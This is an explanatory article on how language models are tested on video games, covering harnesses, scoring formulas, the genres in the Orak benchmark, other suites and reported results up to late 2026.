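# Video games as benchmarks for language-model agents: genres, score normalisation, repeated runs and validity

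## How is a language model tested on a video game?

A video-game benchmark is a test in which a computer program plays one or more video games under fixed rules and receives a score. Researchers built the first of these benchmarks for programs that learned a game by practising it. Since about 2023, they have also built them for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train language models on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Many current models also accept images, and researchers call these vision-language models. The games used include Super Mario, Street Fighter III, Pokémon Red, StarCraft II and Slay the Spire.

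A language model takes in text or images and produces text, so testing one on a game requires software that converts the game into text or images and the model's reply into a move. Much of the disagreement in this field is about that software.

### One step of Super Mario

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 12 popular video games, and its version of Super Mario is a simple example of the whole testing procedure. In Super Mario Bros. (1985), the player guides a character called Mario from the left end of a stage to a flag at the right end, past pits, pipes and enemies. Orak uses the first stage.

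The game supplies only a picture of 256 by 240 pixels. Each kind of brick, pipe or enemy has the same pixel pattern in every frame, so the software can locate every object by matching the picture against stored templates. It sends the positions to the model as text, in (x, y) coordinates. It also sends the same instructions each time, which give the aim of the game, the size of each object, the effect of each action and the required reply format.

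The model controls only Mario's jump. Mario always moves right, and the model replies with a number from 0 (walk on) to 6 (the highest jump). In an example from Park and colleagues, Mario stands at (100, 100) with bricks at (120, 100) and (120, 150), and nothing has moved since the previous step. The software first prompts the model to review its last move, and the model replies that bricks block the way and Mario should jump higher. The software later prompts it for an action, and the model answers with jump level 6. Orak's default setup for this game adds a planning prompt between these two prompts, and a memory of earlier steps.

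The software then carries out the jump, the game advances, and a new picture goes through the same conversion. While the model computes its reply, the game stands still. The cycle repeats until Mario dies, reaches the flag or has used up 100 steps. The score is the share of the distance to the flag that Mario covered:

score = 100 × (distance from start to Mario) / (distance from start to flag)

If the flag is 3,000 pixels from the start and Mario dies after 900, the score is 30 out of 100. Park and colleagues run each model 20 times and report its average score.

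This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The *agent* is the language model operating in a loop in which it receives the state of the game, chooses an action and receives the result. The *harness* is all the software around the model, here the template matching, the prompts, the memory and the code that carries out the jump. An *observation* is what the model receives at each step, which is a list of coordinates here but can be a screenshot, or both, in other tests. The *action space* is the set of moves available to the model, here seven jump levels. A *run* is one play of the task from start to victory, defeat or the step limit; some papers call it an "episode" or "trial". The *raw score* is the result in the game's own units, here pixels travelled, which Orak then rescales to a percentage.

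Terms vary between papers. Some call the harness a scaffold. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) defines the agent as the model together with a particular prompting strategy, so the same model with a new prompt counts as a new agent.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the game as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the game is in a state s(t) that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation o(t) and chooses an action a(t). The game then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on s(t) and a(t), and returns a reward r(t). Because a single observation may leave the state uncertain, the agent's choice depends on the history h(t), the sequence of all observations, actions and rewards so far. In Super Mario, the agent needs two successive lists of coordinates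 to tell whether Mario is rising or falling. The agent's behaviour is a policy π(a | h), which gives the probability of each action given the history. In practice, harnesses cut the history short. Paglieri and colleagues, for example, keep the last 16 observations.

### The same game, tested differently

The game doesn't force any of Orak's choices, and other researchers have made different ones. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) also measures how far Mario travels, but its harness has separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning that the experimenter can switch on or off. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) includes the related Super Mario Land and gives the model only raw screen images and a short description of the aims and controls. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) counts the frames a model needs to finish the first level, so two models that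 both reach the flag can score differently. A reader told only that a model "can play Mario" therefore doesn't know which game, inputs, harness or scoring method was used.

Action spaces vary just as much. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests some models twice on the same games, once with raw mouse and keyboard commands, such as a click at given coordinates, and once with named actions, such as "jump", that a fixed program translates into key presses. The harness also needs a rule for invalid replies. When a move is invalid, BALROG returns a message saying so, plays a default action such as doing nothing, and continues the game.

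### Why games, and for what purpose

Games keep score, so researchers don't need a human judge. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the reward is typically the change in points between two frames of an Atari game. Ouyang and colleagues compute success and partial progress from the game's internal variables. When a game doesn't expose such variables, researchers need another way to measure progress. Zhang and colleagues compare each frame with pictures of level endings taken from YouTube walkthroughs. The 5,734 games in *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) share no scoring interface, so another AI model watches a video of each run and grades it on a five-level scale. The researchers checked this judge against six people on 60 videos. Its rating fell within one level of a human rating in 90.4% of comparisons, against 93.0% between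 pairs of humans. The two rates are close, but "within one level" is a lenient standard on a five-level scale.

An automatic score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues found that the best simple policy in Atari's Tennis was to refuse to play, because an agent that never plays loses no points.

Games also require long chains of decisions in which early choices limit later ones. In the puzzle game Sokoban, pushing one box to the wrong place can make a level unsolvable. Paglieri and colleagues observed in 2024 that the agent benchmarks then in use involved at most a few dozen exchanges between model and environment. They estimated that NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns to complete.

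Researchers can adjust the difficulty by choosing an easier or harder game, or within a single game. BALROG's games range from small grid worlds that people master in seconds to NetHack, which takes them years. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) note in *SmartPlay* that some games generate a new world for every run, which makes a memorised solution much less useful.

People know video games and can play them, so a model's score can be compared with a human's. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers build games around the intuitions people bring to a new task, which makes games a good way to test whether a model has the same intuitions. Bellemare and colleagues valued Atari games because they were made outside the research field. Researchers who write their own tests can unintentionally favour a method they prefer, and Atari's designers had no such method in mind. The games' familiarity is a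 drawback when testing language models, because maps and walkthroughs of famous games are likely to be in the training data.

Fujinuma and colleagues list low cost as another attraction. This was a large advantage with older agents, because Bellemare and colleagues could run an Atari game at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times its normal speed. With a language model, most of the cost comes from the model's replies, and Zhang and colleagues could afford only one run per game for each model.

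Most of the suites are meant to measure general ability, meaning whether a model can perceive, plan and recover from mistakes in a setting that responds to its actions. Orak also has a commercial aim. Most of the researchers behind it work at KRAFTON, a South Korean game company, and they want to use language models to make opponents and companions in games more intelligent. To help with this, they also released about 11,000 samples of play by strong models for training weaker ones.

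The two aims require different harnesses. A studio building a companion character can give the model exact facts from the game's memory, because the finished product will have them too. A researcher testing whether a model can read a screen has to withhold them. Such facts are called *privileged state*, meaning information read from memory or an interface that a human player would have to infer from the screen. Zhang and colleagues forbid it entirely.

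### From Atari to language models

Researchers tested AI on games long before language models existed, and by the 1990s TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, was superhuman. In 2012 the Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers a single interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, a neural network that learned seven of those games from the pixels on the screen, and *Learning to Play* (2026) records success across 57 Atari games by 2020. Text adventures such as TextWorld and Jericho tested agents on reading descriptions and typing commands like "cook potato with oven". *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned NetHack into a research platform that was complex but fast to simulate. In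 2023 Voyager used a language model to play the building game Minecraft, and its success was measured by the items it obtained and the skills it learned. SmartPlay, from the same year, had six small games described in text, including rock-paper-scissors and the Tower of Hanoi, and in 2024 BALROG gathered six existing research environments, including NetHack. The 2025 suites moved to commercial games. In 2026 PlaySuite increased the scale to thousands of independent games, and SpeedrunBench introduced the goal of beating human speed records.

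The agents at the two ends of this history differ in how they come to a game. DQN learned by trial and error. For each joystick action a in a situation s, its network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking that action. Training relies on an identity that the correct values Q* must satisfy:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is the expected immediate reward r plus γ times the value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′, where the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. It stores what happened, and training adjusts the network so that its estimates for the stored moments fit this equation more closely. Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames, using one network design for all seven games but training separately on each.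 In earlier experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, an agent practised a game for 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, or as much as 17 days of continuous play, before the episodes that counted towards its score.

Testers usually present the game to a language model through a prompt. In BALROG's basic protocol, called zero-shot, the opening prompt states the rules and lists the available actions with a brief description of each. The model's weights do not change during play, so anything it learns during the run has to fit in the history that the harness feeds back to it. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts older agents, which follow a fixed or learned mapping from states to actions, with language models, which can put goals and reasons into words and act on them.

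DQN's score measures how well a learning method masters a game after extensive practice on it, whereas a language model's score measures how far knowledge and reasoning acquired elsewhere carry over to the game, provided the game was not in the training data. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues keep three of their games secret, and Varghese and colleagues chose little-known ones. Tests of generality predate language models. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their learning methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, but they were testing whether the methods themselves generalised, and each method still practised every new game from scratch.

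Some work falls between the two. Besides live play, SpeedrunBench has an offline mode in which a model edits a complete list of button presses, sees how the resulting run went and tries again, 200 times by default. The model practises on a single game without any change to its weights.

Published comparisons sometimes give different sizes for the same suite. Ouyang et al. and Varghese et al. both list 23 games for VideoGameBench, counting 13 development games as well as the 10 in the actual test. The years below are those of first release.

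| Suite | Year | Games | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartPlay, Wu and colleagues | 2023 | 6 | Text |
| BALROG, Paglieri and colleagues | 2024 | 6 | Text, or text with an image (TextWorld: text only) |
| VideoGameBench, Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 10, of which 3 secret | Images |
| *lmgame-Bench* | 2025 | 6 | Images, or text from perception modules |
| Orak, Park and colleagues | 2025 | 12 | Text by default; images in some comparisons |
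| GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues | 2026 | 34 | Images |
| SpeedrunBench, Fujinuma and colleagues | 2026 | 9 | Images in live play; none needed offline |
| PlaySuite, Varghese and colleagues | 2026 | 5,734 | Images |

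## Which genres are covered, and what does each ask of a model?

Video game genres group games by how people play them, not by story or setting. Orak covers six genres with two games each, and Park and colleagues describe it as the only benchmark of its kind to cover every major genre. They define action games by fast responses and precise physical control. In adventure games, the player advances a story through dialogue, clues and inference, while in role-playing games, characters grow stronger through fights and quests. In simulation games, the player manages connected quantities, such as time, money and crops. Strategy games require planning, tactics and careful use of resources, and puzzle games require reasoning within a small set of strict rules.

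In all 12 games, the model receives the game state as text by default. The moves, task and scoring differ by game.

### Action and adventure

Street Fighter III is a one-on-one fighting game in which the model plays the character Ken. The model receives both fighters' health, the time left, the special-attack and stun gauges, and the distance between the fighters. The game's programming interface doesn't provide that distance, so an image-recognition program finds the fighters on the screen and the harness labels the gap "very close", "close" or "far". The model picks from about 20 moves, and the harness turns each one into button presses. A fireball, for example, becomes down, down-right, right and medium punch. The task is the single-player mode, which has ten stages against increasingly strong computer opponents. The raw score is the number of stages the model clears before its first defeat.

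In Super Mario, the model receives object positions and chooses a jump level. The raw score is the distance covered in the first stage.

Ace Attorney is a courtroom adventure in which the player defends a client by catching witnesses in contradictions. The model sees the recent dialogue and the Court Record, a list of evidence and people. It can continue the dialogue, open the record, return to an earlier line of testimony, press a witness for details or present a piece of evidence. The task consists of four parts of the first episode: a quiz with three questions and three cross-examinations. The score combines correctness and speed:

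score = 100 × (0.7 A + 0.3 B)

A is the weighted average share of correct answers across the four parts. B is the weighted average of a reference number of steps divided by the number the model took. A model that gets everything right but always takes twice the reference number of steps scores 85. The weights are unequal, and one cross-examination accounts for 40% of the total.

Her Story gives the player a police database of 271 interview clips. Searching for a word brings up at most five clips in which someone says it. The model can search for a word or play a clip from the results. It receives its past searches, the date and a description of each clip found, and the transcript of any clip it has played. The stated task is to uncover the truth about the case, but the raw score is the number of different clips viewed. Park and colleagues point out that the original game also ties its ending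 to the number of clips watched. Even so, a model could score well by searching for varied words without understanding the story.

### Role-playing and simulation

In Pokémon Red, the player catches and trains creatures and battles other trainers. The harness reads the map, the player's position, the team's state, the bag's contents and the on-screen text from the game's memory. The model replies with up to five button presses or calls one of nine tools. One tool finds a path to chosen coordinates and moves the player there, and another selects an attack in battle. The task starts in the player's house and ends when the player defeats Brock, the first of the game's eight gym leaders. The raw score is how many of 12 story events have occurred, such as choosing a first Pokémon, delivering a parcel and arriving in Brock's city.

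In Darkest Dungeon, four heroes explore a dungeon and accumulate stress as well as injuries. The task is the first expedition after the tutorial, with a fixed party. A rule-based program does the exploring, so the model only makes decisions in fights. It sees the acting hero's condition and skills, the rest of the party and the enemies, and it can attack, heal or change the heroes' positions. The party earns up to 40 points for the share of fights it wins. If it wins them all, it earns up to 30 more for surviving heroes and up to 30 for low stress. Each hero's stress runs from 0 to 200, and a dead hero counts as 200. Suppose the party wins every fight, one hero dies and the survivors' stress adds up to 200:

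score = 40 + 30 × 3/4 + 30 × (1 − 400/800) = 77.5

Minecraft is an open world made of blocks, where players gather materials and craft tools. The model acts by writing short JavaScript programs that call ready-made functions, for example to mine a type of block or craft an item. It receives a text list of nearby blocks, its position, health, hunger and inventory, and the time of day. Each of the eight tasks has one target: a crafting table, stone pickaxe, furnace, bucket, golden sword, diamond pickaxe, enchanting table or nether portal. The raw result is whether the target appears in the inventory within 100 steps. Park and colleagues don't explain how this check applies to the nether portal, which in the ordinary game is a structure that the player builds and lights, not an item to carry.

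Stardew Valley is a game about life on a farm. Orak tests only the farming, over the first 13 days. The model starts with 200 gold and has eight actions, including buying seeds, tilling soil, watering, harvesting and going to bed. It receives its location, money, energy and inventory, the weather, the date and the state of each crop. The raw score is the profit in gold.

The difficulty is scheduling. A cauliflower seed costs 80 gold and the crop sells for 175 after 12 days, which multiplies the money by about 2.2. A parsnip seed costs 20 and the crop sells for 35 after four days, which multiplies the money by only 1.75, but reinvesting it over three harvests multiplies it by about 5.4. Energy limits the number of plants, because the farmer has 50 units a day and watering one plant takes 2, so 24 plants use 48. According to Park and colleagues, the best plan is to plant as many parsnips as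 possible on days 1 and 5 and exactly 24 on day 9. None of the models they tested fully followed this plan.

### Strategy and puzzles

In StarCraft II, players collect resources, construct buildings and train an army on a map they can only partly see. The model plays the Protoss, one of three sides, and must beat the game's built-in computer player at the "Hard" setting on one map. It receives a summary of its resources, buildings, units and research, and of the enemy forces it has observed. At each step it lists five commands from a set of 72, such as training a type of unit, scouting or attacking. The raw score is the share of four matches that the model wins.

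Slay the Spire is a card game in which the player climbs a tower, fights enemies with a deck of cards and adds new cards along the way. The model sees its hand, deck, health and special items, and what each enemy intends to do next. It decides which cards to play in a fight and which card to take as a reward afterwards. A rule-based program makes the other decisions, including the route through the tower. The task is to defeat the final boss on floor 50:

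score = floors cleared + 50/3 × bosses defeated

With three bosses in the tower, a model that clears 20 floors and beats one boss scores about 36.7.

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are sentences made of word tiles on the board, and the player changes them by pushing the tiles. For example, nothing can pass through walls as long as "Wall Is Stop" is on the board. The model receives the coordinates of every object and word and a list of the rules in force, and it replies with a sequence of moves up, down, left or right. The task is to clear the first level. The model scores 20 points for breaking "Wall Is Stop", 40 if it also forms a rule that makes winning possible, and 100 if it clears the level.

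The last game, 2048, is played on a 4-by-4 grid. Each move slides all the numbered tiles in one direction, and equal tiles that meet merge into their sum. The model receives the numbers on the grid and chooses one of four directions. The task is to create a tile worth 2,048, and the raw score is the total points awarded for merges. A run ends when the board is full and nothing can merge, or after five consecutive moves that change nothing.

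### How short the tasks are

Six of Orak's 12 tasks use only the opening of a game. The Super Mario Bros. task uses one of 32 stages, and the Stardew Valley task covers 13 days of the 28-day first season. The Pokémon Red task ends at the first gym leader, Ace Attorney within the first episode, Darkest Dungeon after one expedition and Baba Is You after one level. The other tasks are closer to a complete game. Street Fighter III uses all ten single-player stages, Her Story uses the whole archive and Slay the Spire uses a full climb. A StarCraft II match or a game of 2048 is complete in itself.

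Short tasks are cheaper to run, start every model from the same position, and make success easy to check. But opening stages leave out much of what makes a long game difficult. Later in Pokémon Red, the player has to assemble a balanced team and find the way through large caves and buildings. Stardew Valley also offers fishing, mining and friendships with the villagers, all of which take time away from the crops. A score on the opening shows little about how a model would manage these competing demands.

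Short tasks can still be hard. In Park and colleagues' 2025 results, the best model covered an average of 38% of the distance to the flag in Mario.

Repeating a run doesn't broaden the sample either, because Orak always uses the same Minecraft world and fixes the map, enemies and card offers in Slay the Spire. The software can load other content. Park and colleagues used another fighter, another StarCraft II map and the second level of Baba Is You to test small models they had trained on Orak's games, but their main ranking uses only the standard tasks.

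Orak has many games but very few situations within each, while other benchmarks have more tasks per game. GameWorld has 170 tasks in 34 games, an average of five per game. Ouyang and colleagues also list MCU, which has 150 tasks in Minecraft alone.

### Seven abilities, rated by eight people

Park and colleagues also tried to state what each game in Orak demands. Eight people rated every game from 1 to 3 on seven abilities, and the reported rating is what Park and colleagues call the "moderate value", presumably the median. The criteria follow.

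| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule following | One rule | Fewer than five rules | Five or more rules |
| Logical reasoning | One step of reasoning per action | One to three steps | Three or more steps |
| Spatial reasoning | Not needed | Needed in certain situations | Critical to the core of the game |
| Long-text understanding | A few lines | A few paragraphs | More than a page (over 500 words) |
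| Long-term planning | Not needed | Up to three actions ahead | More than three actions ahead |
| Error handling | Not needed | Going back one step | Going back several steps and planning again |
| Odds handling (dealing with chance) | Not needed | The game contains some randomness | Randomness is critical to the core of the game |

The action games were rated higher for spatial reasoning and rule following than for planning and handling long texts. The adventure games were rated highly for logical reasoning and handling long texts, and the role-playing games for planning, logical reasoning and rule following. Both simulation games require planning and rule following, and Minecraft also requires spatial reasoning and error handling. The puzzle games were rated highly for spatial reasoning, logical reasoning and planning. StarCraft II and Slay the Spire were the only games with a rating of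 3 on five of the seven abilities.

Ratings like these can help a researcher choose games, such as Ace Attorney over Super Mario to test the reading of long texts. Researchers can also use them to make predictions, for instance that a model with poor spatial reasoning will struggle with Baba Is You. However, Park and colleagues don't test whether the ratings predict scores, and they don't report how closely the eight raters agreed. Some levels also overlap, so a game that needs three steps of reasoning fits both level 2 and level 3.

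It is also unclear whether a rating describes the whole game or only Orak's task. Stardew Valley received low ratings for spatial reasoning and error handling because earning money from crops doesn't require them, so the raters evidently judged the task in that case. The harness also matters because it determines how much text the model has to read.

The list of seven abilities omits speed and timing, even though Orak defines action games by responsiveness and precise control. Ouyang and colleagues do treat timing as an ability. They describe the runner games in GameWorld, where a character runs forward and must dodge obstacles, as tests of quick reactions and precise timing.

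Even perfect ratings wouldn't explain why a model scored as it did, because most games need several abilities at once and a failure in any of them can end a run. Partial credit can also be mistaken for evidence of logical reasoning. In Baba Is You, many models earned the 20 points for breaking "Wall Is Stop". When Park and colleagues read the models' written reasoning, they found that these models often hadn't worked out that the rule had to go, and they concluded that the success was largely unintentional.

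One remedy is to design tasks around particular abilities. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, criticises BALROG for reusing existing games, having no tasks aimed at particular abilities and not breaking down results by ability. The same criticism applies to most suites of commercial games, including Orak. Results from tasks written for one ability are easier to interpret, but such tasks lack the independence of games made outside the research field.

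### Does Orak cover every genre?

Park and colleagues cite Wikipedia's list of video-game genres for their six categories. They gave each game a main genre based on its gameplay and its publisher's description. Five of the 12 games also have secondary genres. Pokémon Red is partly an adventure game, Minecraft partly a role-playing game and StarCraft II partly an action game. Darkest Dungeon has elements of adventure and strategy, and Stardew Valley has elements of adventure and role-playing.

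Whether a suite covers "all genres" depends on the list of genres used, and researchers use different lists. GameWorld sorts its games into runner, arcade, platform, puzzle and simulation. By Orak's definitions, nearly all the runner, arcade and platform games would be action games, which would put about 23 of GameWorld's 34 games into a single genre. GameWorld also places Wolfenstein 3D, a first-person shooter, under simulation. Many lists have separate headings for sports, racing and shooting games, and Orak contains none of these.

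Genre names help people find games they will enjoy and give some idea of what the player does, but two games in the same genre can require quite different abilities. Baba Is You and 2048 are both puzzle games. Baba Is You has a small board and few solutions, and the player has to find a short sequence of exact moves. A game of 2048 lasts for hundreds of moves, with a new tile appearing at random after each one. In Orak's 2025 results, GPT-5 averaged 100 out of 100 on Baba Is You and about 10 on 2048. With only two games per genre, an average "puzzle score" depends heavily on which two the researchers chose.

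An experiment by Park and colleagues offers evidence on whether games of one genre require the same abilities. They trained two small Llama models on recordings of Baba Is You, then tested them on one other game from each genre. The largest relative gain was in 2048, the other puzzle game, where the larger model's score rose from 0.1 to 3.1 out of 100. The same model's score rose from 4.6 to 9.1 in Ace Attorney and fell in Darkest Dungeon. The researchers conclude that training helps most within the same genre.

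The evidence for this is weak. A player that chose moves at random averaged 5.5 in 2048, so the trained model still did worse than chance. Both puzzles use a grid and the same four directions, so the model may only have learned to give valid replies in that format.

A simplified interface can also remove the skill that defines a genre. Park and colleagues classify Super Mario as an action game because it requires precise timing in jumping and movement. In Orak, the model chooses only the jump, and the game pauses until it answers, so the task mostly tests how well the model judges distances and the arc of a jump.

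Orak also removes some of the demands typical of other genres. StarCraft II has action as a secondary genre because players control individual units at speed, but Orak's commands direct groups of units and the game again waits for the model. Slay the Spire is classed as a strategy game partly because players choose a route, but in Orak a program chooses it. Darkest Dungeon counts partly as an adventure because of its exploration, which a program also carries out. Orak's prompt explains how the rules of Baba Is You work, which players of the original game have to discover.

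Some of these simplifications are reasonable. An experienced player of Street Fighter III thinks of a fireball as one move, not four button presses, and a model that can't produce the button presses would never reach the tactical decisions the researchers want to study. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their prepared text makes conditions favourable for language models, and suggest that this may help developers who want to run small, cheap models in games. But the simplifications also limit what can be concluded from the results. Orak tests some of the decisions that arise in games from six genres, and a good result in its action category isn't evidence that a model has the reactions and control that people associate with action games.

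### What other suites cover, and what is still missing

Most other suites cover fewer genres. Park and colleagues describe V-MAGE as a set of five action games and DSGBench as a set of six strategy games. FlashAdventure consists of adventure games made with Flash, an old technology for browser games, and agents have to complete each story. The table lists these suites with the ones introduced earlier, and most of its task counts come from Ouyang and colleagues.

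| Suite | Games | Tasks | Kinds of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 48 | Grid worlds, a survival game, text adventures, NetHack |
| *lmgame-Bench* | 6 | 6 | Platform, puzzle and narrative |
| V-MAGE | 5 | 30 | Action |
| DSGBench | 6 | not given | Strategy |
| FlashAdventure | 34 | 34 | Adventure |
| VideoGameBench | 10 | 10 | Popular commercial games, with completion as the goal |
| GameWorld | 34 | 170 | Runner, arcade, platform, puzzle, simulation |
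| Orak | 12 | 19, counting each Minecraft item | Action, adventure, role-playing, simulation, strategy, puzzle |

Orak has the widest range of genres in this table. GameWorld has nearly three times as many games, but no category for adventure, role-playing or strategy. Its browser games are light and easy to reset, and long role-playing and strategy games rarely come in that form.

Some games appear in several suites, so adding up the suites would overstate the variety. Versions of Super Mario appear in Orak, *lmgame-Bench*, GameWorld, VideoGameBench and the speedrunning suite of Fujinuma and colleagues. Both Orak and GameWorld use 2048, and BALROG includes a research version of Baba Is You. A model that has seen a lot of writing about Super Mario would have an advantage on several benchmarks at once.

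Few benchmarks so far test exploration of three-dimensional spaces. Orak includes Minecraft, but gives the model a list of nearby blocks instead of the character's view. GameWorld comes closer, since the model plays Wolfenstein 3D and a Minecraft clone from screenshots. *OmniGameArena* (2026) runs on Unreal Engine 5, which studios commonly use to build three-dimensional games.

Team play is covered even less. Orak lets models play against each other in Street Fighter III and StarCraft II, but only one on one. GameWorld includes Fireboy and Watergirl, in which two characters with different weaknesses must help each other through a level. Two specialised benchmarks go further, with PillagerBench putting agents into competing Minecraft teams and *ROAR* (2026) testing them in real-time multiplayer shooting games.

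Orak does not include sound. Park and colleagues note that Minecraft players listen for zombies and that players of shooting games locate opponents by the sound of gunfire.

Whole campaigns are the most expensive gap in coverage to fill. Orak's Pokémon Red task stops after 1,000 steps. A single step can be a walk across the map, but the limit is meant to cover only the journey to the first gym. FlashAdventure requires agents to finish complete stories, and BALROG includes NetHack, which is very long. Researchers who choose long games usually have to run each one fewer times. VideoGameBench runs each game once, while Orak, whose tasks are mostly short, repeats each at least three times.

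## How well do models play games of each genre?

In 2025, Park and colleagues tested 15 language models on Orak's 12 games and compared them with human novices. The scores are a useful starting point because they cover six genres under one set of rules, but developers have since released much stronger models.

### Orak's scores from 2025

Scores run from 0 to 100, and each model's score is an average over 3 to 20 runs. The table gives the scores of two leading models, the best average score by any of the 15 models, and the average score of three novices.

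| Game | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Best of 15 models | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III | 13.3 | 19.5 | 33.3 (Llama 3.3 70B, o3-mini) | 20.0 |
| Super Mario | 38.0 | 31.6 | 38.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 100.0 |
| Ace Attorney | 55.7 | 59.1 | 91.7 (o3-mini) | 87.8 |
| Her Story | 67.5 | 74.9 | 74.9 (GPT-5) | 72.6 |
| Pokémon Red | 83.3 | 88.9 | 88.9 (GPT-5) | 86.1 |
| Darkest Dungeon | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90.3 |
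| Minecraft | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 (three models) | 70.8 |
| Stardew Valley | 59.2 | 92.3 | 92.3 (GPT-5) | 69.8 |
| StarCraft II | 100.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o) | 33.3 |
| Slay the Spire | 51.9 | 26.2 | 51.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 52.9 |
| Baba Is You | 73.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 (GPT-5) | 100.0 |
| 2048 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 25.3 (o3-mini) | 22.7 |

Park and colleagues compared the models overall by ranking all 15 within each game and averaging each model's 12 ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average rank at 3.5, followed by GPT-5 and GPT-4o at 3.6 and o3-mini at 4.0. Moving up one place in a single game improves a model's average by 0.08, so the top three are nearly tied.

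In 10 of the 12 games, the best model equalled or beat the novices. That count overstates how well any one model plays, because the best of the 15 models can differ from game to game. No single model beat the novices in more than five games. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them in only three: Darkest Dungeon, Minecraft and StarCraft II.

The human baseline also rests on little data. In StarCraft II, the novices' average and spread match what one win among three players would produce. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group, recruited 15 people with varying experience for its test on the card game Earthborne Rangers and allowed them up to 60 hours each. The models played four StarCraft II matches each, and GPT-5 won one while the much smaller GPT-4o mini won three.

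Some scores are easier to understand in the games' own units. GPT-5 reached an average of 10.7 of the 12 story events in Pokémon Red, and the novices reached 10.3. The best Minecraft score is equivalent to six of the eight target items. In Street Fighter III, the two best models cleared an average of 3.3 of the ten stages. A completed climb in Slay the Spire scores 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 52, so its runs typically ended far from the top.

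The novices' lead over the models is by far the largest in Super Mario. All the novices reached the flag, while no model in the main comparison averaged more than 38% of the distance. Adding screenshots to the text raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average only to 40.9%. The models misjudged where and how high to jump. Slow replies can't explain the gap, because Orak pauses the game while it waits for the model's reply.

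A model that was good at one game could fail completely at another. o3-mini had the best score in Ace Attorney but didn't reach a single story event in Pokémon Red. Most models with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored at or near zero in Pokémon Red, Minecraft, Stardew Valley, StarCraft II and Slay the Spire. The two larger open models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, did better in some of these games but never won a StarCraft II match or crafted a target item in Minecraft.

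Park and colleagues also had models play against each other in two games, and the models ranked differently. Minitron-8B, a small model from the chipmaker Nvidia, earned the highest rating among eight models in Street Fighter III. In StarCraft II it finished in the second group, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it had lost every match against the game's built-in opponent. Park and colleagues suggest that a live opponent changes the dynamics of the game. Chance could also explain the change in ranking, because each pair of models played at most three rounds of Street Fighter III and a single match of StarCraft II.

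### Strategy: Slay the Spire in late 2026

Some of the clearest evidence of progress since then comes from Slay the Spire. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, an Epoch AI benchmark in which the model has to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Orak makes the game easier by describing it in text and having a program choose the route through the tower.

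The best models win almost every time at the game's base difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs. Six months earlier, the leading models had struggled to beat the game at all. The base difficulty can therefore no longer separate the strongest models.

The hardest setting still separates the top two models from the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs there and Astra won 17%, while the other models won almost none. The gap of three percentage points between the top two could easily be due to chance unless each played well over a thousand runs.

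Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win 85% of runs on the same setting. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a specialist program, not a language model, that won 90 of 100 games at the highest difficulty with one of Slay the Spire's four characters. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. Before each move it can examine up to 262,000 possible positions. The game deals cards and rewards at random, but most runs at this level are evidently winnable, at least with that character, and the language models lose them through weaker play rather than bad luck.

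Fujiwara (2026), a Japanese news report titled *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, covers research in which several models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, played Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty. According to the report, they struggled in the second half of the game and died because they put safety first. Caution can hurt a player in this game because dangerous early fights offer some of the best rewards. A player who avoids them stays healthy for a while but meets the later bosses with a weak deck.

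Epoch AI's researchers also tested models on Slay the Spire 2, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, against about 95% for top human players. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, so the result doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better. But models know less about the newer game, so Mantell and Stewart take the result as a sign that prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the scores on the original.

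### Role-playing: NetHack and the first Pokémon badge

When Paglieri and colleagues tested models on BALROG in 2024, the models had some success in the easier games and made very little progress in NetHack.

On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on its third attempt, after coming close on its first. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that this was, as far as Kenny could determine, the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, which many players consider the easiest character to win with, and needed 37,140 turns. It wrote its own harness and could consult the game's source code. In January, several models had struggled with the game using a harness that Kenny wrote by hand.

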